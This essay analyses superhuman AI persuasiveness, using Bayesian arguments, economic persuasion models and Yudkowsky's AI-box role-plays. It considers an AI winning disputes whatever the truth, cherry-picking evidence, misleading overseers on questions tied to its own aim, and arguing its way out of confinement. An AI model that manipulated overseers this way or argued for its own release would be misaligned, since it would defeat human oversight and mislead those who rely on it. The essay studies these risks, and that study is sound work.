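# Superhuman persuasiveness and the settling of human–AI disputes by argument

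## What it means to settle a dispute with an AI by argument

Superhuman persuasiveness is the ability to change people's minds more reliably than the most skilled humans can. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the content is true. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly treated this ability as a danger to elections, or as a way for an AI system to get people to act on its behalf. It also creates a problem for human–AI disputes, meaning disagreements in which the AI is one of the parties and the human must decide whether to give way. People who disagree often argue the matter out and then presume that the winner is more likely to be right. If an AI can out-argue any human, it wins whether or not it is right, so its winning no longer shows who was right.

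Suppose a hospital board consults an AI adviser about its sepsis policy. The policy requires doctors to give antibiotics within an hour to every patient with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The adviser recommends waiting for test results when the patient is stable. Board members object that stable patients can deteriorate overnight, and the adviser answers with trial figures and a monitoring schedule. They raise the risk of lawsuits, and it answers that too. After an hour of discussion, nobody has an objection left, and the board changes the policy.

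The board may have given way because waiting is the better policy and it came to see why, or because the adviser argues better than anyone in the room. To tell which, one would have to know whether the board would also have given way if it had wanted to wait and the adviser had defended the one-hour rule. If so, the board learned something about the adviser's skill from the hour of argument, but nothing about sepsis. This could happen without the adviser lying, since an honest adviser that had reached the wrong answer would defend it just as ably.

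### Why winning ordinarily counts for something

When two hospital consultants argue about sepsis, they have similar training, so the one who prevails often does so because of a better case rather than greater skill at arguing. Their listeners can also check some of what they hear. A nurse on the board, for example, knows how long the laboratory takes. And a false case tends to be harder to defend, because its defender has to explain away facts that the other side can just report. The truth advantage is how much easier it is to persuade people of a true claim than of a false one when the arguer's skill is held fixed.

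Even among humans, one person is sometimes much better at arguing than the other. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a blogger supposes that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and admits that experts could do the same to him. As a young reader he found Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He later read other eccentric historians, some almost as gifted as Velikovsky, whose theories contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless in ancient history, and he sided with the professors of archaeology.

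An AI and a human could be much more unevenly matched in persuasive ability than two people are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interest. The paper lists greater knowledge and reasoning ability, stronger psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries as possible sources of the advantage. A careful listener might notice manipulation, but there is no trick to notice when the AI's advantage is that it knows more.

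An AI's claims also become harder to check. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and thinks it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. As McKenna (2026) reports in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, the reason is that developers can optimise a system for persuasiveness more easily than for truth. People can tell when something has persuaded them, but on hard questions they often lack the knowledge to tell whether it is true. A board that cannot assess the adviser's reading of a clinical trial has the same difficulty.

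Disputes often end without anyone having proved a point. Vuchinich (1987), in *Starting and stopping spontaneous family conflicts*, studied dinner quarrels in 52 ordinary families and found that most ended with no resolution. The chance of another hostile move stayed constant, so a long quarrel was no more likely to stop at the next turn than a short one. People who work hard at resolving a disagreement may fare little better. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* recalls a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI abilities would advance in one sudden leap. The debate never really resolved, though the wider discussion progressed over the years. Most disputes end because people get tired or decide that continuing isn't worthwhile. When a decision cannot wait, a deadline, a vote or a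 court's verdict ends the dispute.

An AI does not tire of arguing, and its replies cost almost nothing. McKenna contrasts slow, effortful human arguing with the output of large language models. A small calculation illustrates the effect, using a constant chance of reply of the kind Vuchinich found. If each move in a quarrel has an 80 per cent chance of drawing a reply, the quarrel lasts five moves on average, and either side may be the one to drop it. If one side always replies, the average rises to nine or ten moves, depending on who starts, and the other side is always the one that stops. If onlookers treat stopping as conceding, the side that always replies wins every dispute, even if it never makes the better case.

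Deadlines, votes and verdicts can still end a dispute with an AI, because people impose them, but they don't necessarily show who was right. An AI can weaken votes in particular. A majority on a board of nine carries weight partly because nine people have thought about the question separately. If one adviser has persuaded all of them, the vote mostly counts the same influence nine times.

### The argument in four steps

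The central argument about human–AI disputes runs as follows.

1. The AI can win the argument whichever side it takes.
2. What happens equally often whether a claim is true or false is no evidence for the claim.
3. So the AI's winning is no evidence that its claim is true.
4. So argument alone cannot settle the dispute.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about what a particular system can do with particular listeners on a particular question, so experiments can test it. Step 2 follows from probability theory and would hold even if nobody had ever built an AI. The Slate Star Codex essay applies it to pseudohistory: if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and the reader should keep the opinion he started with.

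The remaining steps are inferences, and each depends on a condition. Step 3 follows only if the AI wins *equally often* on both sides. An AI that won 95 of 100 disputes when it was right and 80 of 100 when it was wrong would usually win whichever side it took, but its wins would still be weak evidence that it was right. Step 4 follows only if the exchange yields nothing besides a winner, hence the word "alone". If the adviser cites a trial and a board member reads it, the board learns something that it did not learn from losing the argument.

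Deller reaches a conclusion close to step 3, but about people's beliefs in general. Deller argues that once AI systems have produced large numbers of bad but persuasive arguments, a reader who finds an argument persuasive has no good reason to think it sound. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, a consideration that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Deller compares this to thermal testing of diamonds, which worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a stone that passes the same test.

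McKenna accepts the conclusion but disputes the cause, arguing that the number of fakes ruined the diamond test, regardless of how well each one passed. Arguments of good human quality would do the same damage if AI produced more than anyone could scrutinise. McKenna also points out that intellectuals already argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so a fair share of their arguments must be bad. Deller's best answer, short of concluding that nobody can learn from intellectuals, is that their arguments are scarce.

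For the hospital board, this makes step 1 easier to satisfy than it looks. The adviser only needs to keep giving passable replies to objections for longer than the board has time to examine them, which doesn't require brilliance. But in McKenna's scenario, many actors use AI on every side of a question, so readers at least see the rival arguments and are warned that some of them are bad. The board hears only one adviser arguing one case, so it gets no such warning unless it looks for other arguments.

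One objection to step 1 is that humans have evolved epistemic vigilance, roughly a wariness about what others tell them, which may limit how far anyone can persuade them. In McKenna's account, Deller replies that either vigilant people still accept persuasive AI arguments, or they become so vigilant that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. The second possibility would protect a board from manipulation, but argument still couldn't settle disputes, because a board that no argument can persuade doesn't learn from the exchange.

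### Three abilities that share a name

Much of the disagreement about "superhuman persuasion" comes from using the phrase for different abilities. Researchers who run experiments usually mean a measurable edge over human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with people ranging from online workers to elite debaters with about eight hours of extra coaching. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI's margin over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points. An average advantage of that size can leave most listeners on their original side, so it does not show that an AI can win whichever side it takes. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, use the term more loosely for a program that can win a full competitive policy debate.

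The other extreme is the power to persuade anyone of anything. Yudkowsky gave the classic statement of this idea in 2002, in an imagined dialogue about whether people could safely confine an advanced AI. One speaker says that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The other replies, "I can always just say no." Tadepalli makes the related point that present systems can out-debate people but cannot make them listen.

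*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes an intermediate position. It argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser, but still couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. That level of persuasiveness is enough for the four-step argument. Most serious disputes are about questions such as how to treat sepsis, where listeners cannot see the answer for themselves, and the argument only requires that an AI could win from either side on those questions.

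Being right more often is a separate ability from both. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three AI models diagnosed plant diseases from images and then discussed their diagnoses. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and revised its diagnosis in only 1.3 per cent of cases, yet another model, Qwen-VL, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing a diagnosis. The listener here was a model, so the result is only suggestive about people. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models swayed human debate participants and audiences, but the models could not show that they understood how good the arguments were.

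If an AI adviser is right more often than the board, the board has a reason to follow its advice. That reason is the adviser's record, which the board could act on without any argument. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes this distinction about the post's main example, in which a politician believes an AI's false warning because its earlier warnings proved correct. The commenter would describe this as a temptation to defer to competence, and thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. A board deciding whether to defer should therefore look at how the adviser's past recommendations turned out, which is much better evidence than an hour of debate.

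### Party and judge

In the hospital case the board argues with the AI and also decides who has won. Researchers have proposed another arrangement, called debate, for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a human or a less capable model, picks the winner. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how one version is trained. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in answer A, the AI arguing for A receives a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. Both AIs can present evidence to the judge, which is meant to stop them from making things up.

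This training still rewards winning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that what persuades the judge may not always be honest. They propose a procedure modelled on human mediation, in which the disputing AIs work towards consensus.

A win in debate can still mean more than a win over the hospital board, because debate matches two equally skilled sides, unlike the board's dispute with the AI. When two AIs argue equally well, something other than skill must decide the winner, and it may be the truth. The board could turn its dispute into a debate by having a second AI defend the one-hour rule and acting as judge. The result would be informative only if true claims have some advantage before that judge and the two AIs do not collude, a possibility that the LessWrong post leaves open. Success in debate would therefore not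 refute the four-step argument, which concerns an AI that is itself a party to the dispute.

### From 2002 to Altman's forecast

The worry about superhuman persuasiveness is much older than the AI systems that now prompt it. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky responded to a proposal to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. The same year, he supported his side with two role-plays, which he classed as anecdotal evidence.

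Two decades later, in October 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Altman did not say whether he meant a measurable edge or something closer to Yudkowsky's unlimited power. The order he predicted matters for disputes. If AI became superhumanly persuasive only once it was also reliably right, people who gave way to it would usually end up with the correct answer, even if the argument had proved nothing. Altman was predicting a period in which AI could already win arguments with people without being more intelligent than them in general.

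Sam Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of his October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The four-step argument also applies to accidental persuasion, because it doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to achieve.

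## When winning an argument is evidence of being right

A real AI might win arguments slightly more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Its wins would then be some evidence that it is right, contrary to step 3 of the four-step argument. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating beliefs on new evidence, determines how much a win should raise confidence that the AI is right.

### Bayes' rule and the value of a win

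The rule is easiest to use with odds. Even odds, 1 to 1, mean that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75 per cent. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. For a win in an argument, the ratio is the arguer's win rate when right divided by the arguer's win rate when wrong.

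Suppose the hospital board thinks it 50 per cent likely that waiting for test results is the better policy. A human consultant who argues for waiting wins 70 per cent of such arguments when she is right and 30 per cent when she is wrong. Her win has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, and raises the board's confidence in waiting to 70 per cent. The AI adviser wins 99 per cent of the time when it is right and 95 per cent when it is wrong. Its win has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04, and raises the board's confidence only to 51 per cent. The table adds a poor arguer and the strong AI from the earlier example, with the same 50 per cent starting point. All the win rates are invented.

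| Arguer | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Belief after a win | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor arguer | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Ordinary consultant | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Strong AI | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Superhuman AI | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |

The poor arguer rarely wins, but his win is the strongest evidence in the table because he almost never wins when he is wrong. The superhuman AI would need about 21 wins on the same claim, each before a new listener who had heard nothing of the others, to provide as much evidence as one win by the ordinary consultant.

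The AI's failures are much more informative than its wins. It fails to persuade the board in one of 100 disputes when it is right and five of 100 when it is wrong, so a failure is five times as likely if the claim is false. A failure therefore lowers the board's belief in the claim from 50 to about 17 per cent. Such failures are rare, occurring in about three of every 100 disputes at even odds. They are also evidence only if the board was open to persuasion. A board that had decided beforehand to concede nothing would reject a true claim as readily as a false one, so its refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

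### What a listener can expect beforehand

A board that knows its adviser almost always wins arguments cannot rationally expect to leave a meeting much more confident in the adviser's claim, even though it can predict that the adviser will win. Yudkowsky named the rule behind this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: a person's belief before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. His example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee observed, where accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but also condemned her if she stayed, because they said the devil had detained her. If fleeing is evidence of guilt, staying must be at least slight evidence of innocence.

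At even odds, the superhuman AI wins 97 per cent of the time, which raises the belief by one point, and fails 3 per cent of the time, which lowers it by 33 points. Weighted by how often they occur, the two changes cancel out, as the rule requires.

The rule also means that the belief after a win can never exceed the starting belief divided by the chance of a win, because the belief after a failure cannot fall below zero. For a board that starts at 50 per cent and has a 97 per cent chance of giving way, this ceiling is 51.5 per cent. If its members leave the meeting 90 per cent sure, they have made a mistake, however good the arguments seemed. The most likely mistake is to treat the AI as an ordinary consultant and move to 70 per cent every time it wins. Only 51 per cent of the claims that such a board came to believe at 70 per cent would be true.

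Someone who already knows the truth can expect the listener to move towards it. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two rival hypotheses, each starting at 50 per cent, where the expected belief in the true one rises to 60 per cent. This gain measures how much the listener learns from an exchange. By the same calculation, the ordinary consultant moves an even-handed board 8 percentage points towards the truth on average, while the superhuman AI moves it 0.7 points.

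According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, two parties who start from different beliefs each expect a more informative experiment to reduce their disagreement more than a less informative one, even though they have different expectations about what the other will end up believing. If the adviser and the board are both sincere, they should therefore both prefer a trial of the new policy on two wards to another hour of argument, because the argument would barely reduce their disagreement if the board interpreted it correctly.

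### Selection for appeal

An AI could raise its win rates by producing many arguments and presenting the most appealing.

Suppose that the appeal of an argument is its soundness plus noise. The noise covers everything that makes an argument attractive without making it better, such as a vivid example or a flattering tone. Suppose also that soundness and noise are independent, that both follow the normal bell curve, and that the average argument scores zero on each. The expected soundness of an argument with appeal *s* is then

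*s* × (variance of soundness) ÷ (variance of soundness + variance of noise)

The variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). If soundness and noise have equal spreads, the fraction is a half, and a listener should credit an argument with half the soundness it seems to have. If the spread of the noise is three times that of soundness, its variance is nine times as large and the fraction is a tenth.

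Suppose the AI now writes 100 arguments and shows the board the best-sounding one. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If soundness and noise have equal spreads, the chosen argument has an appeal of about 3.5 and an expected soundness of 1.8, measured in units of the spread of soundness, so the search has found an argument that is likely sounder than average. With the wider noise, the appeal is 7.9 and the expected soundness only 0.8. A board that had successfully judged the soundness of human arguments by halving their appeal would estimate this one's soundness at about 4.

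Selecting the most appealing of many arguments can also outweigh the advantage of arguing for a true claim. Suppose soundness and noise have equal spreads, and arguments for a false claim are on average one unit less sound. The most appealing of 100 arguments for the false claim still has an appeal of about 2.5, while a single argument for the true claim averages zero. The normal curve may understate this problem. If extreme noise is much more common than extreme soundness, the most appealing arguments get almost all their appeal from noise.

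The same effect occurs in auctions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses sealed bids for land that may contain oil. The company that overestimates the land's value most tends to win, so the winner's estimate is too high on average, even if each company's estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Companies can still profit by lowering their bids to allow for it and by gathering more information. A listener can likewise discount an appealing argument, but only if she knows how much of its appeal is noise. She can't learn that about an AI from experience with human speakers, especially if its developers have trained it to be appealing.

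### An AI that never stops arguing

An AI can also raise its win rate through repetition, because it can try again after a refusal, while an agreement may be hard to take back. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that it fails in all of fifty conversations is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so it has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

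The 92 per cent figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose half of all listeners have a 10 per cent chance of giving way in each conversation and the other half never give way. The average chance in a first conversation is still 5 per cent, but fifty conversations with the same listener now succeed only about half the time. A person's resistance to a particular argument probably persists from one day to the next, so 92 per cent is too high for fifty repetitions of the same argument to the same person. It fits better when the AI approaches fifty different people, any one of whom can grant its request.

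Learning, by contrast, raises the AI's chance of eventually persuading the listener. If each conversation has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the AI has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty conversations. If its chance instead starts at 5 per cent and rises by one percentage point after every refusal, because it learns which points failed, that figure is about 96 per cent. But the listener also learns, and may become harder to persuade after the tenth attempt.

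A win is also weaker evidence when the AI can try repeatedly. Suppose the AI persuades someone in a given conversation 10 per cent of the time when it is right and 5 per cent when it is wrong. If it gets only one conversation, a win doubles the odds that it is right, which should raise a listener's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. If it gets fifty, it succeeds at least once 99 per cent of the time when right and 92 per cent when wrong, so a listener who hears only that it succeeded should move from 50 to 52 per cent.

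Someone who also knows the number of refusals can judge the claim better, because on these figures each refusal is slight evidence against it. If the AI first wins in the fourteenth conversation or later, the refusals outweigh the win. If it first wins in the fiftieth, the claim has about a 12 per cent chance of being true. But the person it persuaded is likely to remember only the last conversation. A record of the refusals would correct for that, and a rule allowing only one hearing would prevent the problem.

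### How far a rational listener can be led

Someone who controls what a listener learns can influence her even if she makes no mistakes of reasoning. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

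Without an investigation, the judge acquits all the defendants. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of them. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty test guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant who tests guilty therefore has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions.

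The likelihood ratio of a guilty result is 7 to 3, the same as for a win by the ordinary consultant. This is just enough to raise the judge's probability of guilt from 30 to 50 per cent, and the prosecutor has no reason to make the test more informative. The test does not make her verdicts more accurate. She would get 70 in 100 right by acquitting everyone, and she also gets 70 right with the test, by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones.

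Conservation of expected evidence explains the number 60. A belief of 30 per cent can rise to 50 per cent at most 60 per cent of the time, because 0.3 divided by 0.5 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only limit that rational updating places on the sender, the party who chooses the information. If the judge demanded 90 per cent certainty, the prosecutor could win at most 33 cases in 100, and 30 of those defendants would be guilty. A high standard of proof for changing the policy would therefore limit how often an adviser with an agenda could persuade the hospital board. If the board starts at even odds and acts on the balance of probabilities, the rule allows the adviser to succeed every time.

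This result rules out an AI that could persuade anyone of anything, if its listeners update correctly and know how it chooses the information it gives them. An AI that regularly convinced people of claims they had thought very unlikely would have to rely on their errors, or on their not knowing how it had selected what they saw.

The adviser resembles the prosecutor when it decides which trials to review or which patients to count as stable. But the judge has advantages that the board lacks. She sees how the prosecutor designed the test, and he cannot distort or conceal its result. Kamenica (2019) notes that the model gives the sender more power to commit to a way of communicating than other models do. The judge and the prosecutor also start from the same belief. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. An economist new to AI alignment proposed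 applying the model to persuasive AI in the LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion*. A difficulty raised in the discussion there is that the model needs a list of all possible states of the world, which would be practically impossible to write in most cases. If the board does not know which other trials exist, it cannot interpret the adviser's choice of trials as the judge interprets the test.

### When silence counts against the speaker

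The prosecutor must report everything he finds. In other models the speaker may withhold information, but under certain conditions this doesn't help him. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent or give only part of the truth, but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best to state the true number.

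Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but not misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Under these conditions, an AI adviser with an agenda would be harmless however clever it was, because it could not lie and a board that assumed the worst about every gap would get all the information.

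Grossman's conditions are demanding, though, because the seller must be able to communicate each statement easily and buyers must be able to check it easily. A doctor's medical school and malpractice suits meet both conditions. The doctor's contribution to ulcer research does not, since explaining it might take four years of medical training. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to communicate but impossible to verify. The more an AI's advantage comes from knowing things its listeners don't, the more its position resembles that of the doctor trying to explain the ulcer research.

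Milgrom's buyer must also be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. Nobody can yet check whether an AI has reported everything it knows. When the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. If the adviser has a thousand relevant findings and the board has time for ten, the adviser shows the ten that most favour waiting. The board can infer that none of the other 990 supports waiting more strongly than the weakest of those ten, but not how many count against waiting. A second adviser arguing for the one-hour rule would have a reason to show the board the rest.

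When buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe later, such as a car breaking down. If he offers less than full cover, buyers conclude that he is hiding something. An AI adviser could similarly forecast deaths under the new policy, and the board could compare the forecast with the outcome. A forecast is weaker than a warranty unless the adviser or its developer loses something when the forecast is wrong.

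Both the prosecutor model and the disclosure models assume a listener who knows what the speaker wants, works out what the speaker would do in every case and applies Bayes' rule without error. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple game in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' actions accurately on average, and withheld information accordingly. An AI adviser could be at least as good as these human senders at predicting the board's reactions, and a board that changes its sepsis policy once in ten years gets no repeated feedback.

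### Refusing to be moved

If a listener cannot apply the right discount, she can ignore the argument altogether. Scott Alexander named this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the Slate Star Codex essay about Velikovsky, which first appeared in 2013. If he heard a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it makes complete sense and still refuse to change his mind. He follows the policy only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should apply it far more widely, because almost any politician or swindler could out-argue them.

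Alexander suggests that clever people may be more at risk than others of being misled by an argument, because it hasn't happened to them yet. A bright engineer who has never regretted believing an argument may accept a convincing one for terrorism. Doctors, by contrast, ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have confirmed them, which makes sense in a field where many studies turn out to be wrong.

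How much accuracy a board loses by ignoring arguments depends on who is arguing. At even odds, a board that ignores all arguments is right half the time. If it sided with the ordinary consultant whenever she won and against her whenever she lost, it would be right 70 per cent of the time, so ignoring her lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Doing the same with the superhuman AI would make it right 52 per cent of the time, so ignoring the AI lowers its accuracy by only 2 points. A board that could not tell which of its colleagues' arguments came from an AI would have to ignore them all and accept the larger loss, or listen and risk being misled by the AI.

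The policy also protects the listener's existing beliefs, whether true or false. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He concedes that only people who never learned this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. A law student commenting on the essay gives a case where resistance to argument was right. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, nearly everyone involved had what the student considers very convincing arguments. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student admits that Butler may have been lucky, and a dissent without reasons cannot rule that out.

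Experts would lose more than laypeople by refusing to be persuaded by arguments. In their own fields, they can usually treat being persuaded as fairly good evidence that a claim is true, and research advances partly because they take strange new ideas seriously. If an AI could persuade them of false claims as easily as true ones, they might reasonably stop changing their minds, and the field would slow down. One reply is that human experts would no longer matter, because an AI this persuasive would know more than any of them. That assumes AI won't become this persuasive before it knows that much, but Altman predicted that persuasive ability would come first.

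Milgrom's analysis describes a similar standoff. If the buyer has decided to ignore the salesman, the salesman has no reason to report anything useful, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom considers this outcome unnatural because a buyer who received a precise, verifiable report would surely use it. Likewise, the hospital board can ignore the adviser's eloquence and still read the trials the adviser cites.

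### Judging experts by how they argue

A board that cannot follow the trials may still try to learn from how the adviser argues. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the two give, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

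A layperson will find it hard to judge an expert's arguments directly. Most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field cannot tell whether they are true, and she usually cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion either. But Goldman thinks she can sometimes learn from how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other never answers any of his, she may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, even if she cannot judge any of the answers. Goldman distinguishes this dialectical superiority from debating skill. He also warns that quick and smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

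This is the best case for treating an AI's win as evidence, and it may succeed in part. An AI that answers every objection about sepsis probably knows a lot about sepsis. But the inference requires knowledge to be the best explanation of the performance, and a strong rival explanation is that the AI can produce a plausible answer to any objection. The performance then shows only how able the adviser is. After ten disputes the board has a good idea of that ability, and it learns almost nothing from an eleventh win.

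Goldman's doubts about counting how many experts agree apply more strongly to AI models. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his opinion, and a rumour does not become more credible because four people who heard it repeat it. Five copies of one AI model are closer to the guru's followers than to five independent specialists. Different models trained on much the same text would fall in between.

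Expertise alone doesn't settle whom to believe. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero discusses "strategic expertise", where the listener has no good reason to trust an expert's sincerity and no particular reason to distrust it. Many people are in that position with an AI system whose training they know nothing about. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts the link between expertise and truth, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. If he is right, the board needs to know how often the adviser has been correct, not just that it is an expert.

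### Argument and testimony

The strongest objection to the four-step argument is that an AI may be right far more often than the people it argues with, so the side it takes is itself evidence. This is compatible with everything above about winning. Suppose the adviser picks the correct answer 90 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Its recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a board that starts at even odds should move to 90 per cent on reading it, before any argument. If the adviser then wins the argument with the superhuman rates above, the board should move to 90.4 per cent. If it loses, the board should still think it 64 per cent likely to be right.

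Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. Someone who testifies offers her word, and its value depends on how reliable and sincere she is, whereas someone who argues offers reasons that her listener can weigh. Testimony and argument are easy to confuse when an AI gives both in one conversation.

Testimony can outweigh the board's own opinion. If the board favours the one-hour rule, is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently of the adviser, the probability that waiting is the better policy is still about 79 per cent. *No Trespassing!*, a later criticism of the approach Goldman began, describes two broad ways of deciding between conflicting experts: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. Like Goldman, it considers the first extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a significant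 advantage.

A LessWrong post, *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, starts from a dialogue about AI between Ben Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, in which Goertzel remarked that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than the arguments they could give for them. The post suggests that bystanders usually judge how reliable each side's intuitions are by considering where they came from, how many people share them and how accurate each person's past intuitions were. It proposes that participants in a dispute do the same. For the board, that means scrutinizing its own past decisions as closely as the adviser's.

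The objection is correct only if the 90 per cent figure applies to questions like the one in dispute. An adviser's record on dosage calculations, which anyone can check, may be poor evidence of its judgement on hospital policy. The adviser must also have chosen its side because it judged that side correct. If a manager instructed it to make the case for waiting, or if it has learned to recommend whatever the person asking seems to prefer, its choice of side is no longer evidence that the side is right. And an AI with an aim of its own could answer a thousand routine questions correctly and mislead the board on the one that affected that aim. The board cannot resolve this by letting the adviser argue that it is trustworthy, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser would win that argument even if it were not.

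## The AI-box role-play experiments

People often say they could simply refuse to do what an AI asked, even if it could out-argue anyone. An AI-box experiment tests this claim through role-play between two people. One plays an AI confined to a sealed computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper who can release it. They communicate only by text, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

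### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky devised the experiment for supporters of confinement who told him they couldn't imagine anything an advanced AI could say to convince them against their will. In a July 2002 mailing list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, he wrote that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

According to his page about the experiment, Yudkowsky played his first two games as the AI in 2002, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. He agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in. The players otherwise agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Both gatekeepers released the AI. McFadzean knew before his own game that Russell had done so, but by Yudkowsky's account he replied that this wasn't proof and that he still couldn't imagine being persuaded.

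Yudkowsky later reported three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. They seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of the three games and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

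The one gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game has since explained that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to refuse.

### What the rules do to a dispute

After the game with McFadzean, Yudkowsky published a protocol for future games, in which he wrote that the players were trying to resolve a disputed question, not to play a fair game. He added on the mailing list that both sides should have a fair chance in ordinary role-playing, but that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question. Several of the protocol's rules remove the ways people normally end or settle a dispute.

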